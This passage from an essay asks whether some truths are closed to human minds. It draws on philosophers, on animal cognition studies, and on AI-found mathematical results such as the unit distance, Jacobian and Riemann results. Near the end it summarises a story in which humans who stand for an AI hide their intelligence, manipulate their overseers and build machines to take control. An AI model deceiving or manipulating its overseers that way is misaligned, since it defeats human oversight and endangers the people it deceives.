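In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the mind cannot grasp it using its procedures for forming concepts. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

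McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours does, so that every idea is a copy of some past sensation. This mind could see ice melt and wonder why, but it could never find the true explanation, because it has never sensed an atom and so cannot think of one. However intelligent it was, it would stay puzzled by a world that has nothing mysterious about it, even if it ran a million times faster.

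McGinn believes we are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he thinks we can't form a concept of that property. Through introspection we are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain. He also says a full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. Understanding that theory would seem to require knowing what the bat's experience is like, which he thinks no human can conceive of.

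In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) calls it a "truism" that there are limits to what a mind can understand. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he sees no reason why mental abilities should be different. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, because they lack the concept. Chomsky calls the questions that human minds are equipped to answer "problems" and the others "mysteries". What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

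Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Any theory of the mind has to give it some built-in structure, since things without structure, such as bricks, don't learn. Fodor found it hard to see how that structure could fail to restrict what the mind can believe. He also held that all our basic concepts are innate, even the concept of a proton, and that we form new concepts only by combining these. If so, the concepts a true science needs may not be among the possible combinations. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), the philosopher Michael Vlerick finds this view of concepts very implausible and asks whether Aristotle was born with the makings of the concept of a computer.

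### Whether an inconceivable truth makes sense

Some philosophers doubt that there could be thoughts wholly unlike ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that we are justified in saying a creature has a language only if we can interpret some of its behaviour as speech. To do that, we must translate it and find that much of it is true by our own standards. If we could never translate any of it, we would have no reason to call it speech. Davidson concluded that the idea of a completely untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense.

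Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that what exists doesn't depend on what we can conceive. He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand the general theory of relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like this, a philosopher among them might suspect that the world has laws nobody can conceive of. The suspicion would be correct, and a follower of Davidson who called it meaningless would be wrong. Nagel thought we can intelligibly suspect the same about ourselves, whether or not any higher beings exist to confirm it.

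Nagel's example helps us understand what it would mean for some thoughts to be beyond our reach, but gives no evidence that any are. Davidson's argument is mainly about a complete failure of translation, which the species analogy doesn't require. A superintelligence could share nearly all our concepts, so that we could talk to it about teacups and prime numbers, and still have others that we lack.

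### From limited minds to closed truths

Fodor and Chomsky both rely on roughly this inference:

1. The makeup of every animal mind limits what it can think.
2. The human mind is an animal mind.
3. So our makeup limits what we can think.
4. So some truths are closed to us.

Vlerick accepts everything up to step 3 but denies that step 4 follows, because the same thing can be represented in many ways. He imagines one creature that specifies a point in space by two coordinates and another that divides space into frames, divides each frame into smaller frames, and so on. If each frame splits into a ten-by-ten grid, six rounds of division locate the point as precisely as two coordinates with six decimal places each. Each creature may find the other's method unthinkable, but both can represent any location.

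Step 4 therefore also needs the premise that our limits rule out some facts altogether, not just some ways of representing them. Chomsky comes close to supplying it when he remarks that infinite is not the same as limitless. English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek. The integers go on forever but don't include real numbers such as the square root of two.

The example of English and Greek helps Vlerick. An English speaker can usually report what a Greek sentence says, so English can state the fact even though it lacks the sentence. The integers are a better example for Chomsky, because any attempt to pair them off with the real numbers leaves out almost all the real numbers. The inference would be sound if human thought left out truths the way the integers leave out real numbers, but Chomsky doesn't show that it does.

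Wolpert (2022), in an essay on what we can know about things we can't even imagine, asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited because it consists of finite strings of symbols. It is in one respect, since most real numbers have no finite description in any given language. All the finite texts in a language can go into a single numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically, but no numbered list can include all the real numbers.

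However, a digital superintelligence would also work with finite strings of symbols, so this limit would apply to it too. A limit shared by every possible machine doesn't give a greater mind any advantage over a lesser one. For the species analogy to hold, there must be a truth that a superintelligence could reach and we could not.

Nobody can give an example of such a truth, since anyone who could state it would already have thought it. McGinn instead offers an unanswered question, how the brain produces experience. One objection is that his comparison with monkeys then fails, because monkeys have no questions about electrons. If we can ask McGinn's question, perhaps we already have most of the concepts we need to answer it. McGinn would reply that recognising a problem doesn't guarantee being able to solve it, as with his imaginary mind or a five-year-old trying to understand relativity.

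Wolpert is more concerned with questions that we can't even ask. His example is a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't conceive of a question. If we are in a similar position, we won't feel puzzled, so not feeling puzzled is no evidence that we can ask every question. Wolpert admits that his argument applies to itself, because a limited mind would have to use its limited reasoning to think about its own limits.

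### Writing, instruments and mathematics

Even if an unaided human brain can't grasp some truths, few people do science with an unaided brain. McGinn compared our mental abilities with our ways of moving, saying that we walk well, swim badly and shouldn't even try to fly. Vlerick replies that we do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks judging human knowledge by the brain alone is like judging a crane by its operator's strength.

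Tools can also change how people think. Albert Einstein conceived of relativity with the help of mathematics and physics that other people had developed. Immanuel Kant had argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute, which, if true, would have put relativity beyond human thought. By Vlerick's account, people may well be unable to conceive of relativity without such tools, but they clearly can with them.

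Vlerick discusses an example from another critic of Fodor, the philosopher Rellihan. A colour-blind man learns which things are red by having his wife point them out, just as a chemist uses litmus paper to pick out acids. He still doesn't know what red looks like. Vlerick and Rellihan disagree about whether he has acquired a new concept, but either way he can investigate a property he can't perceive.

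Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of understanding, having an accurate theory of something and feeling that the theory makes sense. People have often felt that an inaccurate theory made sense, as when they believed that the sun went round the earth. Quantum mechanics may be the reverse, since physicists can use its equations to describe a particle that is in two places at once, although perhaps nobody can picture this. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn has shown, at most, that a true theory of consciousness would never feel satisfying.

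That is a good answer to McGinn's appeal to mystery, but it doesn't establish that people could find the theory. Quantum mechanics is one encouraging case, since physicists found it without an intuitive grasp of it. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't proved the human mind free of closure. Vlerick would require anyone who asserts closure to show that no possible tool could overcome it. Nobody can list the tools of the future, so nobody can show this, or show that there will always be a tool that works.

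People invent their own tools, some of which change what they can think next, whereas a dog that lived for a thousand years would have only the tools its owners gave it. If a thousand years of human reflection includes inventing new notation, instruments and branches of mathematics, we can infer little about where it would end up from the limits of today's methods. Those limits matter a great deal if it means one person using only today's methods.

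### Deutsch's universality

The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can already understand anything that can be understood. Under this thesis, called universality, any two minds past the threshold can differ in speed, memory and knowledge, but not in what they could come to understand.

Deutsch defends it in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed and memory, we can make up for it with computers, as people did for centuries with pencil and paper. He thinks that claiming any other kind of gap amounts to claiming that the world is inexplicable, which he likens to an appeal to the supernatural.

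The rest of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation. In a discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he explains that his computer behaves like a universal Turing machine, except that it has a finite memory and will eventually break down. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he considers a person who can't feel love because part of the brain is missing. He says a device that computed the same signals could replace the missing part, and the person could then feel love. Deutsch concludes that humans and artificial minds of human generality have the same range.

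Put in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A universal computer can reproduce whatever any physical mind does.
2. A human brain with enough external memory is a universal computer.
3. So a person can carry out the steps of any mind's thinking.
4. So a person can understand whatever any mind can understand.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, since Bostrom's poodles could carry out the steps of a computation without understanding any of them. A laptop is as close to a universal computer as a brain is, but that doesn't make it understand physics. Deutsch can reply that the laptop lacks the right program, and that people have one that can create and criticise explanations of any kind. But that is a claim about the human mind's program, and we can't use the theory of computation to determine whether it is true.

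His comparison with the supernatural doesn't settle the matter either. Everything in a world can have a natural explanation even if some of its creatures can't understand all of those explanations. McGinn, for example, believes that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans can't grasp.

A reader commenting on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* distinguishes two uses of external memory. When Einstein wrote something down, the important points went back into his brain, and he could reason further with them. But if the commenter built a gigantic computer that simulated a human being in perfect detail, he still wouldn't understand that person in the usual sense, because almost nothing in the simulation would pass through his own mind.

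Very little can pass through a human mind, even in a thousand years. At 40 bits a second, near the top of the reading rates that Zheng and Meister report, a thousand working years bring in

40 bits × 7.2 billion seconds = 288 billion bits = 36 gigabytes

Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Someone who did nothing but read its weights would get about a quarter of the way through in a thousand years. Compression helps when the material has a pattern that the reader can use, as when Newton's laws replace an enormous table of planetary positions. If some truth has no short explanation, a mind with a much larger memory may grasp it, while a human reader would forget the beginning long before reaching the end.

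Even a difference only in speed and memory may therefore be impossible to overcome in practice. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel questions whether the speed and memory of human brains can be expanded as far as Deutsch needs. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) also objects that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so their success wouldn't show that ordinary people have a universal one. That goes too far if the additions are gradual and the person still does the thinking. But it is a fair objection to using Deutsch's argument to support premise 3, because a thousand years of ordinary reflection would give a person more time without enlarging their memory or adding hardware to their brain.

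If Deutsch is right, a person with enough extra memory could understand anything a superintelligence understands, given enough years. That might mean 231,000 years or many trillions. Whether the answer is "never" or "in a trillion years" matters to a philosopher, but it makes no difference to a committee that has an hour to decide.

### What separates people from apes

The species analogy also depends on what separates us from other animals. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The tests covered physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward or comparing quantities, and social tasks, such as copying a solution or using someone's gesture to find a reward.

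| Group | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

If humans simply had more general mental power than apes, the children should have led on both the physical and the social tests, but they were far ahead only on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are specially equipped to learn from other people, which gives them access to everything their culture has accumulated. One weakness of the comparison is that humans ran the social tests for both the apes and the children. The children were also too young to read or count far, and by age twelve they would be expected to lead on the physical tests too.

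In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued for a deeper difference. They think animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but not to relations between relations. To see that a pair of apples matches a pair of cups better than it matches a shoe and a ball, an animal would have to notice that the two items in each matching pair are the same as each other, and that the pairs share this relation. Analogies and abstract rules require this kind of thought.

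Pigeons and baboons seem to pass some tests of "same" and "different", but Penn and colleagues suspect the animals are responding to how varied the display looks. Entropy measures this variety. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With two pictures, the gap is only 1 bit. The animals do much worse with few pictures, as one would expect if they judge by variety, whereas an animal with the concept "same" should find two pictures as easy as sixteen.

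If Penn and colleagues are right, apes and pigeons lack a kind of concept, and more time wouldn't give it to them. Several researchers whose replies were published with the article thought it drew too sharp a line between humans and other animals. Herrmann's results suggest that apes mainly have trouble learning from others. Both accounts could be true, since copying someone's method may depend on seeing how their situation resembles one's own.

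Much of the human lead is cultural. Vlerick cites the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who attribute human success less to innate intelligence than to our ability to learn from others. People with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote anything down, and quantum theory is about a century old. An observer who visited 30,000 years ago could have wrongly concluded that humans would never understand quantum theory.

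McGinn, in passing, confuses a lack of knowledge with a lack of mental ability. He ridicules the idea that humans can know everything by asking us to imagine the same claim made on behalf of Cro-Magnon man. But Cro-Magnons were modern humans, and as far as anyone can tell, a Cro-Magnon baby brought up today could study physics.

Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn mathematics, so culture isn't the whole explanation. A brain must first be able to absorb a culture. But we usually compare one chimpanzee's brain with the work of billions of people over thousands of years. The difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain, each working alone from birth, would look much smaller.

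### Whether there are further steps above

Even if some change in the brain gave humans a range of thoughts that no other animal can have, it wouldn't follow that another change could give us a further range. The theory of computation has a simple example in which such gains come to an end.

A machine with a fixed number of internal states and nowhere to keep notes will fail to tell whether the brackets match in some rows of opening and closing brackets, however long it runs. A machine with a hundred states, for example, can't have a different state for every number of opening brackets from zero to a hundred, so it will confuse two different counts.

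Adding a stack, a pile of notes of which only the top one can be read, lets the machine handle any row of brackets. It adds a note for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. There are still problems it can't solve. With a second stack, it can move notes back and forth between the two piles to reach any note, which makes it as powerful as a Turing machine. A third stack makes some jobs quicker but doesn't let it solve any new problems.

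An observer who had seen only the first two improvements might have expected the third to be just as dramatic. Humans may be like the machine with two stacks, in which case a superintelligence could think much faster and remember far more without having any thoughts that we couldn't have. Or we may be like the machine with one stack, in which case it could have thoughts that we couldn't. We know from the machines that a series of real improvements can end, but not where minds are in such a series.

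Wolpert argues by induction that since every other species we know of has limits it can't conceive of, we should expect to have them too. The induction draws on several steps in ability, from paramecium to rat to monkey, and not just the step from apes to people. But none of the other species has writing or mathematics, or can discuss what it might be missing. If these abilities carry a mind past the threshold, the other species are poor evidence about minds that have passed it.

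Wolpert asks whether language and culture have given us new kinds of ability or only more of the ones we had. He considers language badly limited and thinks mathematics may inherit its limits. He also considers whether AI systems that come after us might conceive of things that we can't.

Bostrom's other comparison, between people with and without a particular mental ability, avoids some problems with comparing species, because two people can share a culture and differ in one ability, such as understanding language. But these cases show what happens when a mind loses an ability that most people have, and give no example of a mind with an ability that all people lack. Better evidence would be a machine whose discoveries people still couldn't understand after years of explanation, with every tool they could devise.

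## Whether people can follow what machines have found

Machines already play chess and Go better than anyone alive, and in 2026 they settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations. People may still be able to understand these results, even though they didn't discover them. If they can, the results are not examples of thoughts that are permanently out of our reach.

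### Finding, checking and understanding

Finding a result, checking that it is right, and understanding why it is right are different things. Understanding is the hardest to test for, but people who understand a proof can usually shorten it, say which parts matter, and adapt it to other problems.

Factoring shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 works. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. If a 200-digit number is the product of two 100-digit primes, checking the factors takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications and some additions, which a patient person could do in a day. Finding them by trying one possible factor after another could take around 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, or about 3 × 10⁸⁰ years on a computer that does a trillion a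 second. Much better methods exist, but they are still vastly slower than multiplying. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. A person who checks the multiplication learns that the factors are right, but not how to find them.

A judge can even check some claims by asking questions, without seeing an answer. Suppose a friend says that two brands of cola taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You secretly toss a coin to decide which brand to pour, and your friend has to name it. Someone who was only guessing would get twenty in a row right about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, you can be confident that the colas differ, although you still can't taste the difference. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that longer exchanges let a judge with modest computing power check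 far harder claims, such as which player would win a perfectly played game of Hex on a huge board. As far as anyone knows, the judge would need an astronomically long time to work that out alone. The judge becomes almost certain who would win, without learning how to play well. But the method only works for claims with a precise mathematical meaning, so it can't check a claim like "this plan is safe".

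### What players learned from chess and Go programs

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, so its ideas about the game need not match ours. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from the program. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving them. They conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't have, but that people can grasp it.

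This is direct evidence, because the grandmasters were learning ideas that a machine had reached first. But there were only four of them, and they may have learned to recognise certain types of position, and so found the right move more often, without knowing why it was right. The experiment also covers only concepts that the method could extract and illustrate, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach.

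*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines how such programs affected professional Go players, using more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. To grade each move, the researchers had a superhuman program compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice, using 58 billion simulated game patterns in total, or about 10,000 per move. Players made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

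The study suggests that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition. Another possible explanation is that some players memorised the moves the programs played most often. If a program does the grading, players who copy a program will score well whether or not they understand the moves. So the improvement is good evidence that people can use what machines find, but weaker evidence that they understand it.

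A Go player can win with a move that nobody can explain, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go. In a September post, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) raised a related worry about a famous open question on the equations that describe fluids. The question has little direct practical importance, he explained, because engineers already simulate fluids well, but he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it as a source of further advances.

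### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, most points have four neighbours at that distance. A finer grid can give them more. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 spacings. If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, each such point has 16 neighbours one unit away. Larger grids allow better choices than 65, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any exponent even slightly above 1, the number of pairs would be less than n to that power once n was large enough.

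An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. It found ever larger sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ pairs exactly one unit apart, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version of the proof and their reactions to it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from richer systems with more and more dimensions, then projected the resulting points onto the plane.

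Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, explains why people were unlikely to try this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one richer number system and let the set of points grow. Every such system gives the same bound as the original grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The bound improves only if the region stays the same size while the number of dimensions rises. Another co-author, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered raising the number of dimensions, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail after a lot of work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians say the model's patience and focus stood out.

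People understood the proof quickly. OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He also spent much of a weekend thinking about variants. The shortened version is a few pages long, and following it requires a background of about a year of graduate study in algebraic number theory. Sawin noticed that the argument needs only one suitable prime number, though the model had used many.

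The example worked out by Alon and colleagues has an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin then raised it to 1.014, according to Senger (2026) in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. If we ignore constant factors, the smaller exponent guarantees twice as many unit-distance pairs as points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. With Sawin's exponent, 2 × 10²¹ points are enough.

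The proof required no new concepts. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial extension of the original grid and says it adds no powerful new tools to geometry. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the model's counterexample could have found it a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one, but says nobody had any particular reason to bring them together to do so.

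Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure what the experts were missing. Imagine the shortest hint that would let them reconstruct the proof. If the hint is k bits long and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because experts without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints. "Look for a counterexample" seems to be a one-bit hint, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. But it is worth more to people who strongly believe the conjecture. If they give it only a 5% chance of being false, the hint is worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

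Gowers guesses that experts would have needed only a fairly short hint to find this proof. If so, a faster mind could find such a proof first by trying possible hints, and slower minds could then follow it. A millionfold speed-up is enough to try every hint of up to about 20 bits. Gowers doubts that AI will stay limited to such proofs, and in May he expected it to solve problems soon that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

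### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that use polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. Some of these rules are locally reversible, meaning that two inputs very close together never give the same output. The conjecture was that any such rule is reversible everywhere, so that no two inputs give the same output, however far apart.

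In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that work by Claude Fable led to it. Their own computer check carries the date of the announcement. Part of the check is easy enough to do by hand. One of the three formulas in the counterexample is

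2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both make one of the rule's three formulas equal zero. For the second input, the terms are 2 + 4.5 − 6.5. Each of the other two formulas also gives the same result for both inputs, so the rule isn't reversible everywhere. A slightly longer calculation shows that it is locally reversible.

These calculations don't explain why such a rule exists. Tao discusses the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post dated the day after the announcement. He says it looks like "a massive miracle", because about 1,300 quantities have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

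By then, mathematicians had already worked out a more geometric explanation, which Tao retells with fewer unexplained coincidences. The rule that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic can't be reversible everywhere, because different inputs can give the same output. For example, three inputs give (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), since the linear factor can be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. But a slight change to the input moves the three roots only slightly. As long as the linear factor's root stays apart from the other two, we can still tell which root belongs to it, so nearby inputs never give the same output.

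The remaining step is to cut the set of inputs down to something equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one particular cut works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, studied the formulas directly and can explain from simple properties which terms appear, but not the coefficients. Mathematicians therefore understand most of the example, and the part they can explain uses ideas much older than the conjecture.

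### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of it, and of a more general version, that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and he didn't publish a paper.

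Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that checking a major proof usually takes months. The organisations behind Lean confirmed this one the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he also ran the proof through two separately written checkers, and neither found an error. The checks rely on people only to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis.

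Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but they don't yet understand it. Alpöge published a short outline, but it doesn't make sense to experts in the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. One of them told the magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

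It is also too early to tell whether the proof contains new concepts. In March, Tao said that solving a problem like this would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026) recalls this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and concludes that the proof is too long and rough to show which it took. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao says that on a very early look, the proof seems to use the full power of two large existing areas of mathematics, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

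Much of the difficulty may come from how Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof rather than from its ideas. Alpöge said that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. He bet that most of it was unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version less than a two-hundredth as long.

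The table shows how long it would take to read several Lean proofs at ten seconds a line. The figures for the unit distance proofs come from *Beyond the Library* (2026). Both of these proofs assume two earlier theorems.

| Lean proof | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, shorter version | 14,831 | 41 hours |
| Unit distance, longer version | about 33,000 | 92 hours |
| Riemann, compact version | about 76,000 | 211 hours |
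| Riemann, readable version | about 300,000 | 833 hours |
| Riemann, original | about 17 million | 24 working years |

A person could read every line without understanding it, and the compact version may be harder to follow than the longer one written for readers. Still, five days of editing shortened the task from most of a career to a few months.

Proofs written by people can also take a long time to understand. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

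Experts had more success with an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI released on 6 October. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through it and found only hidden connections between old ideas. Two of the mathematicians studying it had developed some of the techniques it used, which must have helped. The full proof may also contain only connections between old ideas, but it draws on a much wider range of mathematics, so no single group is likely to know all the parts.

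### Minds far above ours

A machine can be well ahead of people at finding results that people can still understand. People failed to settle the unit distance conjecture for eighty years, then understood the machine's disproof within weeks. For results like that, it at least makes sense to convert the machine's lead into human years, even if nobody knows the right number.

These cases are much weaker evidence about a mind far above ours, partly because people chose the questions. Erdős and Riemann stated their problems in terms that other mathematicians could understand, so any answer had to connect with concepts we already had. A much greater mind might be most interested in questions we couldn't state, as Wolpert worries, and no list of solved human problems would include them.

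The machines also learned from people. Language models train on human writing, and Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof to earlier work by mathematicians. AlphaZero is the exception because it had no human teacher, but a child can learn the rules of chess, and even AlphaZero's strangest idea is about where to put at most 32 pieces on 64 squares.

The enormous length of the Riemann proof's first version is also weak evidence that some truths have no explanation short enough for a person to understand, because a proof can be far longer than it needs to be.

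A greater mind might also be better at explaining things. AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian example and confirm some of his calculations. With better teachers, people may come to follow results that would baffle them today. But they could also be misled by a clear explanation that isn't the real one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the solution to the fluid problem that OpenAI had announced in September. They found that the Lean proof didn't match the written proof that came with it. A reader could have known that the Lean proof was valid and followed the written one without learning why the Lean proof worked.

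Even a lasting failure to understand a machine's result would be hard to interpret. Victor Wang, another co-author of the unit distance paper, thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been a bit longer. If nobody understands some enormous proof after ten years, that may be because nobody thought it was worth ten years of work. So far, people are willing to put effort into the Riemann proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about it. But they had had the proof for only eleven days, which is far too short a time to tell whether people can't understand it or just don't understand it yet.

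## What thinking cannot settle without observation

Mathematicians needed only the proof and a computer to check the Riemann proof, but doctors checking a new drug need patients, who take months to get better or worse. Under Premise 4, a problem is unsolved because it needs more thought, so a machine that can do a thousand years of thinking in a day should have an answer that day. If the problem needs more data instead, the comparison to years of human reflection overstates what the machine can do.

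### The charge of thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he traces the belief to a sentence by people who hoped to build a superintelligence. They wrote that even humans could probably solve the remaining technical difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them.

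Kelly replies that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that AI will speed up science and that a simulated cell could run faster than a real one, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version on The Technium, he adds that success often goes to whoever keeps repeating an experiment until it works. This objection is weaker, since a machine can also keep repeating an experiment for as long as a person would.

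Even the scenario that Kelly mocks includes some waiting. In it, a new superintelligence learns to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories, and receives the parts by courier two days later. For a mind running at a million times human speed, those two days would last nearly 5,500 subjective years.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. The program found a pattern in those structures that people had missed, but it needed the laboratories' data to find it.

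### Pieces already on the table

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, separates the question of how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion from the question of whether experiments can go faster than the ones we are used to.

Some inventions came long after their parts were available. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight carrying people was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 1660s. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator, the Antikythera mechanism, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made gearwork as complex.

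These examples suggest that thought is sometimes what is missing, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because we choose them already knowing what worked. Someone in ancient Rome had no way to know that cloth and hot air were worth combining and that thousands of other pairs weren't. An inventor would also have had to test different fabrics, some of which would have burned.

The reply's other example is a portrait of Napoleon, six pixels by seven. It contains only about 168 bits, but half the people in one study recognised him, because they had seen his face before. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only 20 bits. A person who had never seen a picture of Napoleon could study the same pixels for a thousand years without learning his name. How much a mind can learn from a new observation depends heavily on the observations it has already made.

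### Half a billion years in three days

Yudkowsky makes the strongest case against Kelly in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ would be 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to flicker, delivering one bit per second for about a month and a half. The 4.2 million bits form a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, then a third, and scientists realise they are watching a film of a universe with different physics. By the fifth frame, their theory predicts the picture almost exactly.

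The humans eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation, and that the beings who run it are slow and not very bright. They hide how clever they are and talk their way onto the aliens' internet. They trick someone into mixing the contents of some vials, which grow into tiny machines that the humans control. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

The whole plot takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans:

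500,000,000 × 365.25 days ÷ 3 days ≈ 61 billion

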